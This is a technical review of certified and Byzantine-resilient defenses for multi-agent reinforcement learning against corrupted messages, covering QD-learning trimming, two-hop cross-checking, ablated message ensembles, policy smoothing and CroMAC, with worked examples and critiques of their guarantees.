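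Xie, Mou and Sundaram (2021), in *Towards Resilience for Multi-Agent QD-Learning*, designed a version of QD-learning that tolerates up to $F$ Byzantine agents among each honest agent's neighbors. The network must be *$(2F+1)$-robust*, which means that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with $2F+1$ or more neighbors outside that group. Even after that member drops $2F$ values, it still uses a value from at least one outside neighbor, so trimming can't split the team into groups that never influence each other.

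Under this condition, the honest agents' values converge with probability 1, but only to somewhere near the optimum. This is partly because nobody can learn a lying agent's true costs, so Xie and colleagues aim for the best policy for the honest agents alone. Trimming can also make influence one-way, since agent A may keep B's value while B drops A's. If A starts at 0 and B at 10, their values meet at the true average of 5 when both move equally, but at 10 when only A moves.

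For networks with changing one-way links and no attackers, Xie and colleagues prove that the final error is at most $R$, the largest gap between the Q-values that any two agents would learn from their own costs alone. The agents are sure to pick the best action in a state only if the actions' true Q-values in that state differ by at least $2R$, so the guarantee is weakest for agents with very different costs.

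### Cross-checking through two-hop neighbors

In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026), agents compare copies of each value instead of trimming extremes. The attacker can alter or drop messages on up to $F$ links in each round of communication, but every agent is honest. At each step:

1. Every agent sends its Q-value, labeled with its identity, to its neighbors.
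2. Every agent discards messages that carry its own label or a label that arrived more than once, then relays the rest to its neighbors.
3. For each teammate, the agent counts the matching copies it has received and accepts a value that appears at least $3F+1$ times.
4. The agent uses the accepted values in the ordinary QD-learning update.

The threshold is $3F+1$ copies because the attack can produce at most $3F$ false ones. An attacked link can mislead the agents at both ends, so up to $2F$ agents may hold a false copy after the first round, and the attacker can falsify another $F$ copies in the second.

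The network has to supply enough true copies. The number of routes between two agents is the number of neighbors they share, plus one if they are directly linked. In an *$(r,r')$-redundant* network, every pair has either at least $r$ routes or at most $r'$, and the pairs with at least $r$ connect the whole team. Lee and Panagou require $r = 6F+1$ and $r' = 0$. Of $6F+1$ true copies, the attacker can spoil $2F$ in the first round and $F$ in the second, which leaves the $3F+1$ needed. Pairs with no routes never accept each other's values. Acceptance is therefore always mutual, and the algorithm behaves exactly like QD-learning on a different network with no attacker. If the agents keep trying every action in every state, their Q-values converge to the true optimum with probability 1.

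A designer can check this condition in time proportional to the cube of the number of agents, whereas no efficient general test for $(2F+1)$-robustness is known. But the condition is demanding. Lee and Panagou build networks that meet it by linking $r$ hub agents to every other agent, which takes seven hubs and 42 of the 45 possible links for ten agents and $F = 1$. Relaying also makes traffic grow with the square of the number of neighbors.

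They simulated that network with ten robots and six tasks, each needing a pair of robots. In every round, the attacker replaced the values sent over one random link with 10,000. For each of the six tasks, the new method learned the same best pair as QD-learning did without an attack. The trimming method chose the wrong pair for four tasks, even though the network met that method's robustness condition.

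The value 10,000 was far above any honest value, so dropping the highest value should always have removed it. The trimming method's errors therefore probably came from dropping honest values, which supports the argument about one-way influence.

### The actor-critic successor

Tables of Q-values become impractical when there are many states. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) extends the idea to agents that each train a policy and share the parameters of two models, a critic and an estimate of the team's average reward. It adds a second objection to what it calls "blind" trimming, which is that false values inside the accepted range survive and bias the result, as the two reports of 2.3 did in the drone example. An attacker can introduce this small bias at every training step.

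In the successor method, an agent accepts the most common copy of a teammate's parameters if it appears at least $r - F$ times. Each pair of agents must have either at least $r$ routes or at most $r - 2F - 1$, with $r > 2F$. For $F = 1$ and $r = 3$, the threshold is two copies. A pair with three routes still has two true copies after an attack, while a pair with no routes can receive at most one forged copy. This setup needs only 24 of the 45 possible links among ten agents, partly because it assumes a weaker attacker, with $F$ now limiting the total number of attacked links across both rounds.

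If both shared models are linear, their parameters converge with probability 1 to the same limits as they would without an attack. The policies converge to a stable point of the attack-free learning process, which may not be the best possible policy.

The simulation used small neural networks, which the theorem does not cover. Ten agents learned to form a circle around a landmark while the attacker added offsets to the parameters sent to a single agent over one or two of its links. Over five training runs, Lee and Panagou's method reached the reward of a team under no attack, whether one or two links were attacked. An entry-by-entry trimmed mean and a method that combines trimming with projection both ended with lower rewards, as did a team with no defense.

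These comparisons cover only attacks on links. Xie and colleagues designed their trimming for agents that lie, which is a harder problem, and Lee and Panagou acknowledge that their exact convergence depends on excluding such agents. If the agents signed their messages, a single intact copy would prove what the sender sent, so networks with far fewer links might be enough to protect against links that alter messages, though neither paper tests this.

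Relayed copies, like signatures, don't protect against a hijacked agent that sends the same false value to all its neighbors. Every copy matches, so the two-hop check accepts the value however extreme it is. Trimming would at least discard the value if it fell outside the range of the honest ones.

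## Voting over subsets of messages, with a guaranteed action

A receiver can also take the median, or a vote, over actions instead of messages. It works out what it would do based on a small group of messages, repeats this for many different groups, and then takes the action with the most support. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication* (Sun et al., ICLR 2023) presents this defense as the Ablated Message Ensemble, so named because each decision leaves out ("ablates") some of the messages.

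The main attraction of voting over subsets of messages is a *certificate*, a proof that the receiver's action stays within stated limits under every attack of a stated kind. (This is unrelated to the digital certificates that cars attach to their messages.) The learned filters and reliability scores worked against particular attackers but did much worse once an attacker trained against them. A certificate depends only on how many messages the attacker controls, not on the attacker's skill or knowledge.

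### An idea from image classification

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, dealt with attackers who change a few pixels of an image as much as they like. Their classifier looks at only $k$ randomly chosen pixels out of $d$ and guesses what the image shows. It does this many times and returns the most common guess. If an attacker has changed only a few pixels, most random choices contain none of them, so most of the votes stay the same. With $\rho$ changed pixels, the share of votes for any label can shift by at most

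$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-\rho}{k} \Big/ \binom{d}{k},$$

which is the probability that a random choice includes at least one changed pixel.

On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, voting over subsets of 45 pixels was about 97% accurate and certified more than half of the images against any change to eight pixels. For eight changed pixels, $\Delta$ is about 0.38, so a label with over 88% of the votes is sure to keep its majority.

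There are too many ways to choose 45 pixels to try them all, so Levine and Feizi estimate the votes from a sample, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. This risk hardly matters for one image, but an agent makes many decisions in sequence, and Sun and colleagues point out that the guarantee weakens with every step. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 200 steps is about 18%. A small team exchanges few enough messages that the defense can try every combination, which removes this source of error.

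### Training on one subset and acting on all of them

A *k-sample* is a subset of $k$ messages drawn from all those an agent received at one step. During training, each agent does the following at every step:

1. It receives $N-1$ messages, one from each teammate, and updates its history $\tau$.
2. It picks one k-sample at random, with every k-sample equally likely.
3. It acts on its history and those $k$ messages, ignoring the rest.
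4. It updates its policy from the reward, using any standard learning algorithm.

There is no attacker at this stage. The result is the *ablation policy* $\hat\pi(\tau, [m]_k)$, where $[m]_k$ is the $k$-sample. The agent never knows which teammates it will hear from, so it has to learn to act sensibly on messages from any $k$ of them.

In deployment, the agent runs this one network on every possible k-sample and combines the results. This is the *ensemble policy* $\tilde\pi$. If the actions are discrete, such as "fly east" or "hover", it takes the one with the most votes:

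$$\tilde\pi(\tau, m) = \arg\max_a \ \#\{\,[m]_k : \hat\pi(\tau, [m]_k) = a\,\}.$$

If the actions are continuous, such as a speed or a steering angle, it takes the coordinate-wise median:

$$\tilde\pi(\tau, m) = \mathrm{median}\{\,\hat\pi(\tau, [m]_k) : \text{all } [m]_k\,\}.$$

In a team of ten drones, each drone receives nine messages. With $k=2$, these form $\binom{9}{2} = 36$ pairs, so the drone runs its network 36 times and gets 36 proposed actions. Training takes no more computation than usual, since there is only one network, but the number of runs in deployment grows quickly. In a team of thirty with $k=5$, each drone would need 118,755 runs per decision. It would have to sample subsets at random instead, and the guarantee would then hold only with high probability.

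### The certificate for discrete actions

Suppose at most two of the nine messages are false, so $C=2$. Call a pair *clean* if both its messages are honest and *contaminated* otherwise. If exactly two messages are false, the seven honest ones form $\binom{7}{2} = 21$ clean pairs, and the other 15 pairs are contaminated.

The attacker can influence only those 15 votes. If an action receives 16 or more, at least one of its votes must have come from a clean pair. The winning action is therefore one that the ablation policy would choose after hearing only honest messages. That is the whole proof, and in general the winning action needs more than

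$$\binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-1-C}{k}$$

votes, the number of k-samples that contain at least one false message.

The receiver can check this at every step by counting votes, without knowing which messages are false. How often the count is high enough depends on how well the honest messages agree:

- If at least 16 of the 21 clean pairs propose the same action, the winner always reaches 16 votes. It may still be a different action, because the other five clean pairs and the 15 contaminated ones could give a rival 20.
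- If at least 19 clean pairs agree, the attacker can't change the outcome, since no rival can get more than 17.
- If the clean pairs split 11 to 10, the attacker can put all 15 contaminated votes behind a third action, which wins. The receiver can see that 15 is too few for a certificate, but the method takes the action anyway.

Sun and colleagues suggest training several ablation policies with different values of $k$ and switching between them. In the main text they recommend a smaller $k$ for more robustness, but in an appendix they suggest a larger one when the winning action has too few votes. With a smaller $k$, false messages contaminate a smaller share of the subsets, but a larger $k$ gives each subset more information, which may bring the honest votes closer together.

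A certified action may have very little support from clean pairs. Suppose ten clean pairs propose east, ten propose north and one proposes west. If all 15 contaminated pairs also propose west, west wins with 16 votes and passes the check. The one clean pair that proposed west may have combined messages from the two drones with the worst view of the valley.

Levine and Feizi prove a stronger guarantee, that the attack does not change the answer. Here, their simpler condition would require at least 34 of the 36 pairs to agree before the attack. Sun and colleagues use a weaker guarantee, whose condition honest teams can meet with much less agreement.

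### The certificate for continuous actions

Two continuous actions are rarely identical, so counting votes doesn't work. The median needs a different condition, which is that more than half of all k-samples are clean:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

With nine messages, $C=2$ and $k=2$, 21 of the 36 pairs are clean, so the condition holds. Suppose each pair proposes a speed. At least half of the proposals, here 18, are at or above the median. Only 15 proposals come from pairs that aren't clean, so at least one clean proposal must be at or above the median. By the same argument, at least one clean proposal is at or below it. The median therefore lies between the lowest and highest clean proposals.

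If an action has several coordinates, such as speed and heading, the argument applies to each one separately. Sun and colleagues call the resulting set the range of the benign actions. Unlike the discrete certificate, this one doesn't require the honest messages to agree. The designer can ensure in advance that the certificate holds by choosing a suitable $k$, and $k=1$ always works as long as fewer than half of the messages are false. But the less the honest messages agree, the wider the range and the weaker the guarantee.

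The table shows how the numbers work out for a team of ten. "Votes needed" is the threshold for the discrete certificate.

| False messages $C$ | Subset size $k$ | All subsets | Clean | Contaminated | Votes needed | More than half clean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 126 | 70 | 56 | 57 | Yes |
| 1 | 5 | 126 | 56 | 70 | 71 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 36 | 21 | 15 | 16 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 84 | 35 | 49 | 50 | No |
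| 3 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 36 | 15 | 21 | 22 | No |

With two false messages, the continuous guarantee holds for pairs but not for triples, because only 35 of the 84 triples are clean. An attacker who controls the other 49 proposals can move the median as far as the action limits allow. The attacker can also always prevent a discrete certificate with triples, since it requires 50 votes and the clean triples supply at most 35. With three false messages, only $k=1$ works, and each proposal then rests on a single message.

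In larger teams, if a share $c$ of the messages is false, the share of subsets of $k$ messages that contain no false ones is roughly $(1-c)^k$. This stays above one half as long as $c < 1 - 2^{-1/k}$, so the method can tolerate almost 50% false messages with $k=1$, about 29% with $k=2$ and about 13% with $k=5$.

### Unsafe actions between safe ones

Sun and colleagues argue that actions inside the range are usually reasonable. If some honest messages suggest driving at 40 mph and others suggest 50, then 45 should be fine too. They concede that an action inside the range can be unsafe in extreme cases, and such a case is easy to construct.

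Suppose a drone is flying straight at a tree. Eleven clean pairs propose turning 20 degrees left and ten propose turning 20 degrees right, and either turn would avoid the tree. In the worst case, the attacker can make all 15 contaminated pairs propose flying straight ahead. Sorted from left to right, the 36 proposals are 11 left turns, 15 straight ahead and 10 right turns. The two middle proposals, the 18th and 19th, are straight ahead, so the drone hits the tree. The certificate is still correct, because 0 degrees lies between 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right.

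Taking the median of each coordinate separately causes a related problem. Now suppose 11 clean pairs propose flying east at 5 m/s and ten propose flying north at 5 m/s. If the contaminated pairs propose 5 m/s in both directions, 26 of the 36 eastward speeds and 25 of the northward speeds are 5 m/s. The median is 5 m/s in both directions, which sends the drone northeast at about 7 m/s, a direction and speed that no clean pair proposed.

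A discrete vote avoids both problems because it never blends actions. For a task where blending actions is dangerous, a designer might do better to give the drone a short list of maneuvers than a continuous steering angle.

### Tests against fixed and learned attackers

Sun and colleagues tested the ensemble on three tasks, using $k=2$ in their main comparisons. For teams of nine or ten agents, this is the largest subset size that guarantees a clean majority when $C=2$.

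In FoodCollector, each of the nine agents receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs. If two messages are false, 15 of those pairs, just over half, contain no false message. An agent loses a full point for touching poison and half a point at each step until it has eaten all its food. In one version the agent moves in one of eight directions or stays put, and in another it sets its acceleration in two dimensions.

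In InventoryManager, ten distributors restock three products and lose points when their stock doesn't match demand. Each distributor tells the others how many units of each product its buyers asked for.

In the digit recognition task, nine agents look at the same handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset. Each agent sees a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, moves its patch at least four times while exchanging learned messages, and then helps the team guess the digit.

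The fixed attackers followed simple rules. In FoodCollector, they sent random messages. In InventoryManager, they shuffled the demand figures, swapped the figures for the most and least popular products, or reflected each figure around the average. For example, if a distributor's true figures were 20, 7 and 3, swapping would give 3, 7 and 20, and reflecting would give 0, 13 and 17.

In these two tasks, the learned attackers were trained by reinforcement learning, with the victim's losses as their reward. They were strong but did not have quite all the freedom the certificate allows. In InventoryManager, for instance, the attacker could choose how to divide demand among the products but always reported the correct total.

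Sun and colleagues compared the ensemble with an agent trained on all messages without any defense and with adversarial training, here with the agent and two learned attackers taking turns to train against each other. The results in FoodCollector and InventoryManager, averaged over five training runs, were clear:

- With one or two false messages, the ensemble earned about as much as it did with no attack.
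- The undefended and adversarially trained agents lost a great deal of reward, and both sometimes fell below agents that never communicated.
- With three false messages, where the guarantee no longer applies, the ensemble still did better than both.

In digit recognition, learned attacks badly misled both other methods but not the ensemble. The ensemble also made agents more robust in FoodCollector when they trained with QMIX, a different learning algorithm.

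The failure of adversarial training is surprising because it often helps against small changes to images or observations. Sun and colleagues suspect that the agent couldn't adapt because it had many teammates, any of them might send corrupted messages, and the corruption could be large. Adversarial training gave fairly reliable protection in Yu and colleagues' tests, but those used teams of five and mostly different attacks, so either result may depend on the setting.

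These experiments don't compare the ensemble with any of the message filters or reliability scores that existed at the time. They show only that it works better than having no defense and better than one common training method.

### How much of the protection comes from the certificate?

The stable reward with one or two false messages fits the theory. In the continuous tasks, the clean majority holds by design. When two messages are false in the discrete version of FoodCollector, the certificate also requires the winning action to get at least 14 of the 28 votes. Sun and colleagues don't report how often it did, but they describe the condition as sufficient but not necessary and say the defense works well without it. They also tried larger subsets in this task with two false messages, and the ensemble was still more robust than the undefended and adversarially trained agents, even though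 subsets of that size leave no clean majority.

Part of the protection seems to come from acting on only two messages. In FoodCollector with two false messages, an agent that acted on a single random pair, without voting, earned much more than the undefended agent, even though its pair included at least one false message 46% of the time. Perhaps training on random pairs keeps an agent from relying too heavily on any one teammate. It also helps that the agent sometimes draws no false messages, while the undefended agent uses them at every step.

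The results with three false messages have a similar explanation. In FoodCollector, only 10 of the 28 pairs are then clean, but 15 of the others combine a false message with an honest one, and only three are entirely false. The proof covers the worst case, in which one false message is enough to decide the action, whereas a trained policy can often still use the honest message. This is encouraging, but it was observed with these attackers and policies, and a better attacker might exploit the mixed pairs more successfully.

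In digit recognition, the ensemble still performed well when six of the eight messages were random. Only one of the 28 pairs of messages was clean, so a clean majority can't explain the result. Random messages were probably not very harmful. The undefended team also performed moderately well when only a few messages were random.

### What the proof takes for granted

The receiver needs only an upper bound on the number of false messages, not the exact number, according to *Towards Robust and Adaptable Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2023), a dissertation that presents the method again. But if the bound is too low, a harmful action can pass the check. Suppose the ten drones assume $C=2$ and require 16 votes, but three messages are false. Those messages contaminate 21 pairs, so a harmful action can win 21 votes and pass without support from any clean pair. An attacker who can pose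 as several senders, like the car with three pseudonyms, can exceed the bound in this way.

Removing suspicious messages before the vote would allow a larger $k$. Sun and colleagues propose a simple test that uses a policy trained with $k=1$ to get an action from each message separately, then compares each action with the median. On average over 20 episodes with two hijacked agents and six honest ones, the hijacked agents' messages led to actions farther from the median than the honest agents' messages did.

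In a team of 30 with three false messages, the largest safe subset size $k$ is 5. Removing one false message raises it to 8. But if the test removes an honest message instead, all three false ones remain among the other 28. Only about 35% of the subsets of size 8 are then clean, so the guarantee fails. If every message had been kept, with $k=5$, 55% of the subsets would have been clean.

False messages must make up less than half of those each agent receives, and an even smaller share if $k$ is above 1. Because this limit applies to each receiver separately, it doesn't matter whether a Byzantine agent sends the same falsehood to every teammate or a different one to each.

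A message counts as clean only if it is what the sender would have sent without the attack. It is reasonable to assume that honest agents' messages are clean in FoodCollector, where agents report what their own sensors detect, but less reasonable when agents pass on what they have heard. If a hijacked drone tells three honest drones that the hiker is in the western ravine and they repeat this in their next messages, the receiver gets four false reports because of one compromised sender.

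Digit recognition has this weakness. Each agent's next message depends partly on the average of the messages it has received, and the attack altered some of the messages going to every agent. After the first step, the attacker could therefore have influenced an honest agent's message. The receiver's memory can cause the same problem. The certificate compares actions given the history $\tau$, so if earlier false messages have distorted that history, a pair of honest messages may still lead to a bad action.

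The certificate covers one agent's action at one step. Two drones lifting a stretcher could each take a certified action and still pull in opposite directions. The FoodCollector and InventoryManager experiments don't test for such conflicts, because no agent's actions affect another agent in either environment.

**Overlapping information.** Sun compares the need for redundant messages to multi-factor authentication, which requires more than one proof of identity. If only one of the nine teammates has seen the hiker, its message appears in 8 of the 36 pairs. The other 28 pairs will probably propose continuing the search and outvote them. With $C=1$, the certificate requires nine votes because any one sender can influence eight, and it can't make an exception for an honest sender.

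FoodCollector may not have the same problem. An agent reports another's food only when it happens to see it, but receivers keep the latest message from each teammate, so reports from several agents that passed the same food can probably build up.

Yu and colleagues blame this reliance on consensus for the ensemble being slow in their tests without an attack. Their teams of five also made the continuous condition harder to satisfy. With four messages and $C=1$, exactly half of the pairs are clean, which isn't enough, so only $k=1$ satisfies it. Their attacks also didn't limit the number of false messages. If each message has a 30% chance of being false, two or more of the four are false about 35% of the time, and the certificate doesn't cover those steps.

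## Guarantees on the return, and other certificates

An episode can go badly even if every action in it has a certificate. Suppose a drone must search a ravine to the east or one to the west, and the honest messages support both about equally. Of the 36 pairs of messages, 11 clean ones propose east, 10 clean ones propose west, and 15 are contaminated. The attacker can add those 15 votes to either side, which brings that side to at least 25 votes, and the certificate requires 16. The attacker can therefore send the drone east and west on alternate steps, so that it never reaches either ravine, even though each move has the support of at least one clean pair.

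Sun and colleagues therefore also prove guarantees on the return over a whole episode, one for discrete actions and one for continuous ones.

### Discrete actions and the worst clean episode

If the winning action has enough votes at every step, the return under attack is at least the lowest return that the ablation policy could get without an attack:

$$\min_{\zeta \sim (\tilde\pi,\, \nu)} r(\zeta) \;\ge\; \min_{\zeta \sim \hat\pi} r(\zeta).$$

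Here $\zeta$ is an episode, $r(\zeta)$ is its return, and $\nu$ is any attack on at most $C$ messages per step. As before, $\tilde\pi$ is the ensemble policy and $\hat\pi$ is the ablation policy.

The proof matches each attacked episode to a clean one. At every certified step, at least one k-sample of honest messages leads to the action that the ensemble took. The ablation policy draws its k-samples at random, so without an attack it could happen to draw exactly those, take the same actions and collect the same return. (The match fails if false messages have already altered the receiver's memory.)

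The guarantee compares the return under attack with the worst clean episode that could happen, even if that episode is very unlikely. In the drone example, the ablation policy acts on one random pair, so it is roughly equally likely to choose east or west at each step. The chance that it alternates perfectly for 20 steps is about one in 524,000. An attacker can make this happen every time without violating the guarantee, because the worst clean episode is at least as bad.

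The bound can also be no higher than the return from doing nothing. A FoodCollector episode lasts 200 steps, and the half-point penalty per step for uneaten food can add up to 100 points. If the ablation policy could fail to finish its food in even one clean episode, the bound is −100 or lower before discounting. An agent that never moves also scores −100, provided it isn't touching poison.

Sun and colleagues suggest estimating the worst clean return by running the ablation policy during training. But the worst episode in a sample is usually better than the worst one possible, so the estimate is likely to be too high and is no longer a guarantee. In 10,000 clean runs, for example, the chance of seeing the alternating drone even once is about 2%.

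### Continuous actions and the loss term

The guarantee for continuous actions starts from the ablation policy's average clean return, which makes it look much stronger. Let $V_{\text{clean}}(s)$ be that policy's expected discounted return from state $s$ without an attack, and $V_{\text{attack}}(s)$ the ensemble's under the worst attack on at most $C$ messages per step. If most k-samples are clean, then

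$$V_{\text{attack}}(s) \;\ge\; V_{\text{clean}}(s) - \frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma\,\epsilon_P V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

- $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference in immediate reward between any two actions in the range of benign actions, over all states.
- $\epsilon_P$ is the largest difference those two actions can make to the probabilities of the next state. It is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states, so it runs from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap).
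- $V_{\max}$ is the largest size, positive or negative, of any policy's expected return from any state.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

The fraction comes from bounding $G$, the largest gap between the two returns over all states. At one step, the ensemble can lose up to $\epsilon_R$ in reward, and up to $\gamma V_{\max}\epsilon_P$ in later return by ending up in a worse state. The gap from the next step onward adds at most $\gamma G$ after discounting. So $G \le \epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\epsilon_P + \gamma G$, and solving for $G$ gives the fraction.

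When $\epsilon_R = 0.1$, $\epsilon_P = 0.02$, $V_{\max} = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is at most $(0.1 + 0.18)/0.1 = 2.8$, which is a useful bound. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 increases the bound to $(0.1 + 0.198)/0.01 = 29.8$. This is uninformative because expected returns lie between −10 and 10, so they can't differ by more than 20.

Smaller differences in reward wouldn't help much, because even with $\epsilon_R = 0$ the bound is vacuous once $\epsilon_P$ reaches $2(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is 0.22 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.020 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

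A smooth environment can still have a large $\epsilon_P$, although Sun and colleagues expect it to be small. If a simulator moves the drone without any randomness, two slightly different accelerations lead to two different positions, so the next-state distributions don't overlap. $\epsilon_P$ is then 2 however close the positions are, and the bound is vacuous for any $\gamma$ of 0.5 or more.

Random drift makes the two actions' possible next states overlap. If wind adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 metres to the drone's position, an $\epsilon_P$ of 0.02 requires the two actions' target points to be within about 5 centimetres of each other. A measure based on the distance between next states would probably suit robots better.

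### Voting over a sample of subsets

Large teams have too many subsets to try them all. Sun and colleagues' cheaper version draws $D$ different subsets at random and takes the vote or median over those. For continuous actions, the guarantee holds at a step if more than half of the sampled subsets are clean. With $n_1$ subsets in total, of which $n_2$ are clean, the probability is

$$p_D = \sum_{j=\lfloor D/2\rfloor+1}^{D} \binom{n_2}{j}\binom{n_1-n_2}{D-j} \Big/ \binom{n_1}{D}.$$

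In a team of ten with two false messages, an agent can form $n_1 = 36$ pairs from the messages it receives, and $n_2 = 21$ of them contain no false message. If it samples five pairs, most are clean with probability 0.66. If it samples 31, a clean majority is certain, because only 15 pairs are contaminated. The return guarantee requires a clean majority at every step, so these probabilities multiply across steps. The table assumes a fresh draw at each step.

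| Pairs sampled | One step | All of 50 steps | All of 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 1 in 870 million | $2 \times 10^{-36}$ |
| 15 | 80% | 0.002% | $10^{-19}$ |
| 29 | 98.6% | 50% | 6% |
| 31 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In InventoryManager, where an episode lasts 50 steps, sampling avoids only five of the 36 network runs for a team of this size before the guarantee starts to fail. The agent may still do well without the guarantee, as it did in the single-pair tests in FoodCollector, but the evidence for that is experimental.

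Sampling is useful in larger teams. With thirty agents, $k=5$ and three false messages, there are 118,755 subsets, and 55% of them are clean. A sample of 1,001 subsets, less than 1% of the total, has a roughly 94% chance of having a clean majority at every one of 200 steps.

For discrete actions, the winning action's vote count matters too. If the action gets $u$ of the $D$ votes, the probability that a clean subset supports it is, according to Sun and colleagues, at least the probability of drawing fewer than $u$ contaminated subsets. For a unanimous vote of five pairs in the team of ten, this lower bound is 99.2%.

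This figure describes the draw before anyone has seen the votes. If the honest pairs disagree so much that five of them never vote alike, while all the contaminated pairs vote west, a unanimous vote occurs only when all five pairs are contaminated. A receiver that sees one should then be certain that the action is bad. It is safe to conclude that an attacker can produce a unanimous vote without any clean support in at most 0.8% of steps.

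### The price of randomized ablation

When there are too many subsets to try them all, a defense can sample them instead, but this can take thousands of runs. In image classification, Levine and Feizi classify an image from a few randomly chosen pixels at a time and vote over many such choices. To certify one image, they run the classifier 1,000 times to find the leading label and another 10,000 times to estimate its share of the vote. The certificate then holds with 95% confidence.

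Keeping 45 pixels of a handwritten digit lowered accuracy by about 2.4 points from the 99.1% of an ordinary network. The median certificate covered eight pixels, but an actual attack had to change a median of 31, so the proof understated the protection against that attack. With 100 pixels kept, accuracy rose to 98.8% and the median certificate shrank to four pixels. Sun and colleagues face the same trade-off in choosing $k$. Accuracy fell much more on small colour photographs, where a version that certified a median of seven pixels was 78.3% accurate, compared with 93.0% without the defense.

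Levine and Feizi mark the removed pixels as missing. Another method replaces them with random values, and its median certificate on the digits covered only four pixels, probably because the classifier can't distinguish real pixels from random ones. By the same reasoning, the defense should mark the messages it withholds from a receiver as missing rather than replace them with noise.

### Policy smoothing for teams

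Subset voting offers no guarantee if an attacker can alter every message, even slightly. *Randomized smoothing* handles small changes by adding random noise to many copies of the input and taking the most common answer. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the noisy inputs look almost the same with and without the attack, so the answer rarely changes.

Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to each agent's observation. They add bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ 10,000 times and count the resulting actions. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the most common action and $p_B$ an upper bound on that of the runner-up. The agent keeps its action under any change to its observation of length up to

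$$d = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a split of 90% to 10% gives $d = 0.128$, and a split of 60% to 40% gives only 0.025.

Each such certificate has up to a 1% chance of being wrong. Certifying four agents for 200 steps takes 800 tests, and if each had the full 1% error rate, the chance that all 800 were right would be 0.03%.

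Mu and colleagues respond by controlling the expected share of issued certificates that are wrong, a weaker aim than issuing no wrong ones. They also multiply each agent's *p-value*, which measures the evidence that its top action has at least half the votes, by an estimate of how much the agent's action matters to the team. This second step is questionable because the multiplier is a difference in estimated returns. Doubling every reward would double the multiplier and could change which agents pass, even though the evidence about their actions would be the same. The usual proof for this kind of error control doesn't cover such a product.

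To bound the return, they search a tree of possible episodes:

1. At each state, find each agent's most common action under noise.
2. If the test for that action passes, follow it. If the test fails, follow the runner-up as well, as a separate branch.
3. Continue until every branch ends. The lowest return found is the bound, and it applies to changes up to the smallest certified length along the way.

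If one agent is doubtful at each of 20 steps, the search has about a million branches. Pruning helps when rewards are never negative, because the search can drop a branch once its return so far exceeds the lowest return found. The search follows only one next state for each joint action, so it suits environments without randomness.

Mu and colleagues tested two-agent and four-agent games with two training methods and three noise levels. In 10 of the 12 cases, the certified return equalled the return under an actual attack, so the bounds were tight. The certified changes were small, between 0.012 and 0.038 in the observation's units. (One printed value of 0.284 is almost certainly a slip for 0.0284, since 10,000 samples can't support more than about 0.2 at that noise level.)

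A certified return can be tight and still be poor. One team had a certified return of −20 on the four-agent game and also scored −20 under attack. If messages are part of the observation, this method covers small changes to them but not completely false messages.

Smoothing can also lower the performance of the policy it certifies. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), smoothing with $\sigma = 0.10$ cut clean success to about 65% for every policy tested. The paper therefore deploys the unsmoothed policy, which the certificate doesn't cover.

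### CroMAC and bounds on action values

*Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (Yuan, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents CroMAC, a method that assumes an attacker may shift every entry of every message by up to $\varepsilon$. CroMAC tries to keep the best action's estimated value above the others throughout that range, using *interval bound propagation* instead of sampling. If an input with centre $c$ and margin $r$ passes through a layer $Wx + b$, the output has centre $Wc + b$ and margin $|W|r$, where $|W|$ is $W$ with each weight replaced by its absolute value.

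Suppose two message entries $x$ and $y$ both equal 1, and the estimated values are $2x + y$ for flying east and $x - y + 2$ for flying west. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, east's value is $3 \pm 0.3$ and west's is $2 \pm 0.2$. East's lowest value, 2.7, is above west's highest, 2.2, so the attack can't change the action. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the intervals overlap, so the method can't certify the action, although east would still win. The intervals are safe but pessimistic because they allow east's lowest value and west's highest to occur together, which no single pair of entries can produce.

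CroMAC uses these intervals in training:

1. An encoder compresses the true state, which is available in the simulator, into a vector $z$.
2. The method computes an interval for each action's value when every entry of $z$ shifts by up to $\kappa\varepsilon$.
3. A penalty discourages overlap between the chosen action's interval and those of clearly worse actions.
4. Another encoder learns to produce nearly the same vector from the agent's history and the messages. Deployed agents use this one, since they can't see the true state.

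The proof covers only the step from $z$ to the action values. The step from the messages to $z$ depends on training and on the constant $\kappa$, which Yuan and colleagues tuned by experiment; a value of 3 worked best on one Hallway task. Their analysis doesn't guarantee this step, because it subtracts two error margins that should be added and includes a term for differences between honest messages that doesn't shrink with $\varepsilon$. CroMAC therefore has no complete certificate against changes to messages. Even a complete certificate would bound only the network's estimate of the return, which may be wrong.

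In tests, CroMAC often withstood attacks better than Sun and colleagues' ensemble. The table gives average success rates on Hallway with three agents and on a StarCraft map. The attacks change messages in the most harmful direction, and the stronger attack makes larger changes than those used in training.

| Task and method | No attack | Attack as in training | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
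| Hallway, CroMAC | 93% | 91% | 66% |
| Hallway, ensemble | 98% | 62% | 10% |
| StarCraft, CroMAC | 65% | 59% | 34% |
| StarCraft, ensemble | 38% | 38% | 43% |

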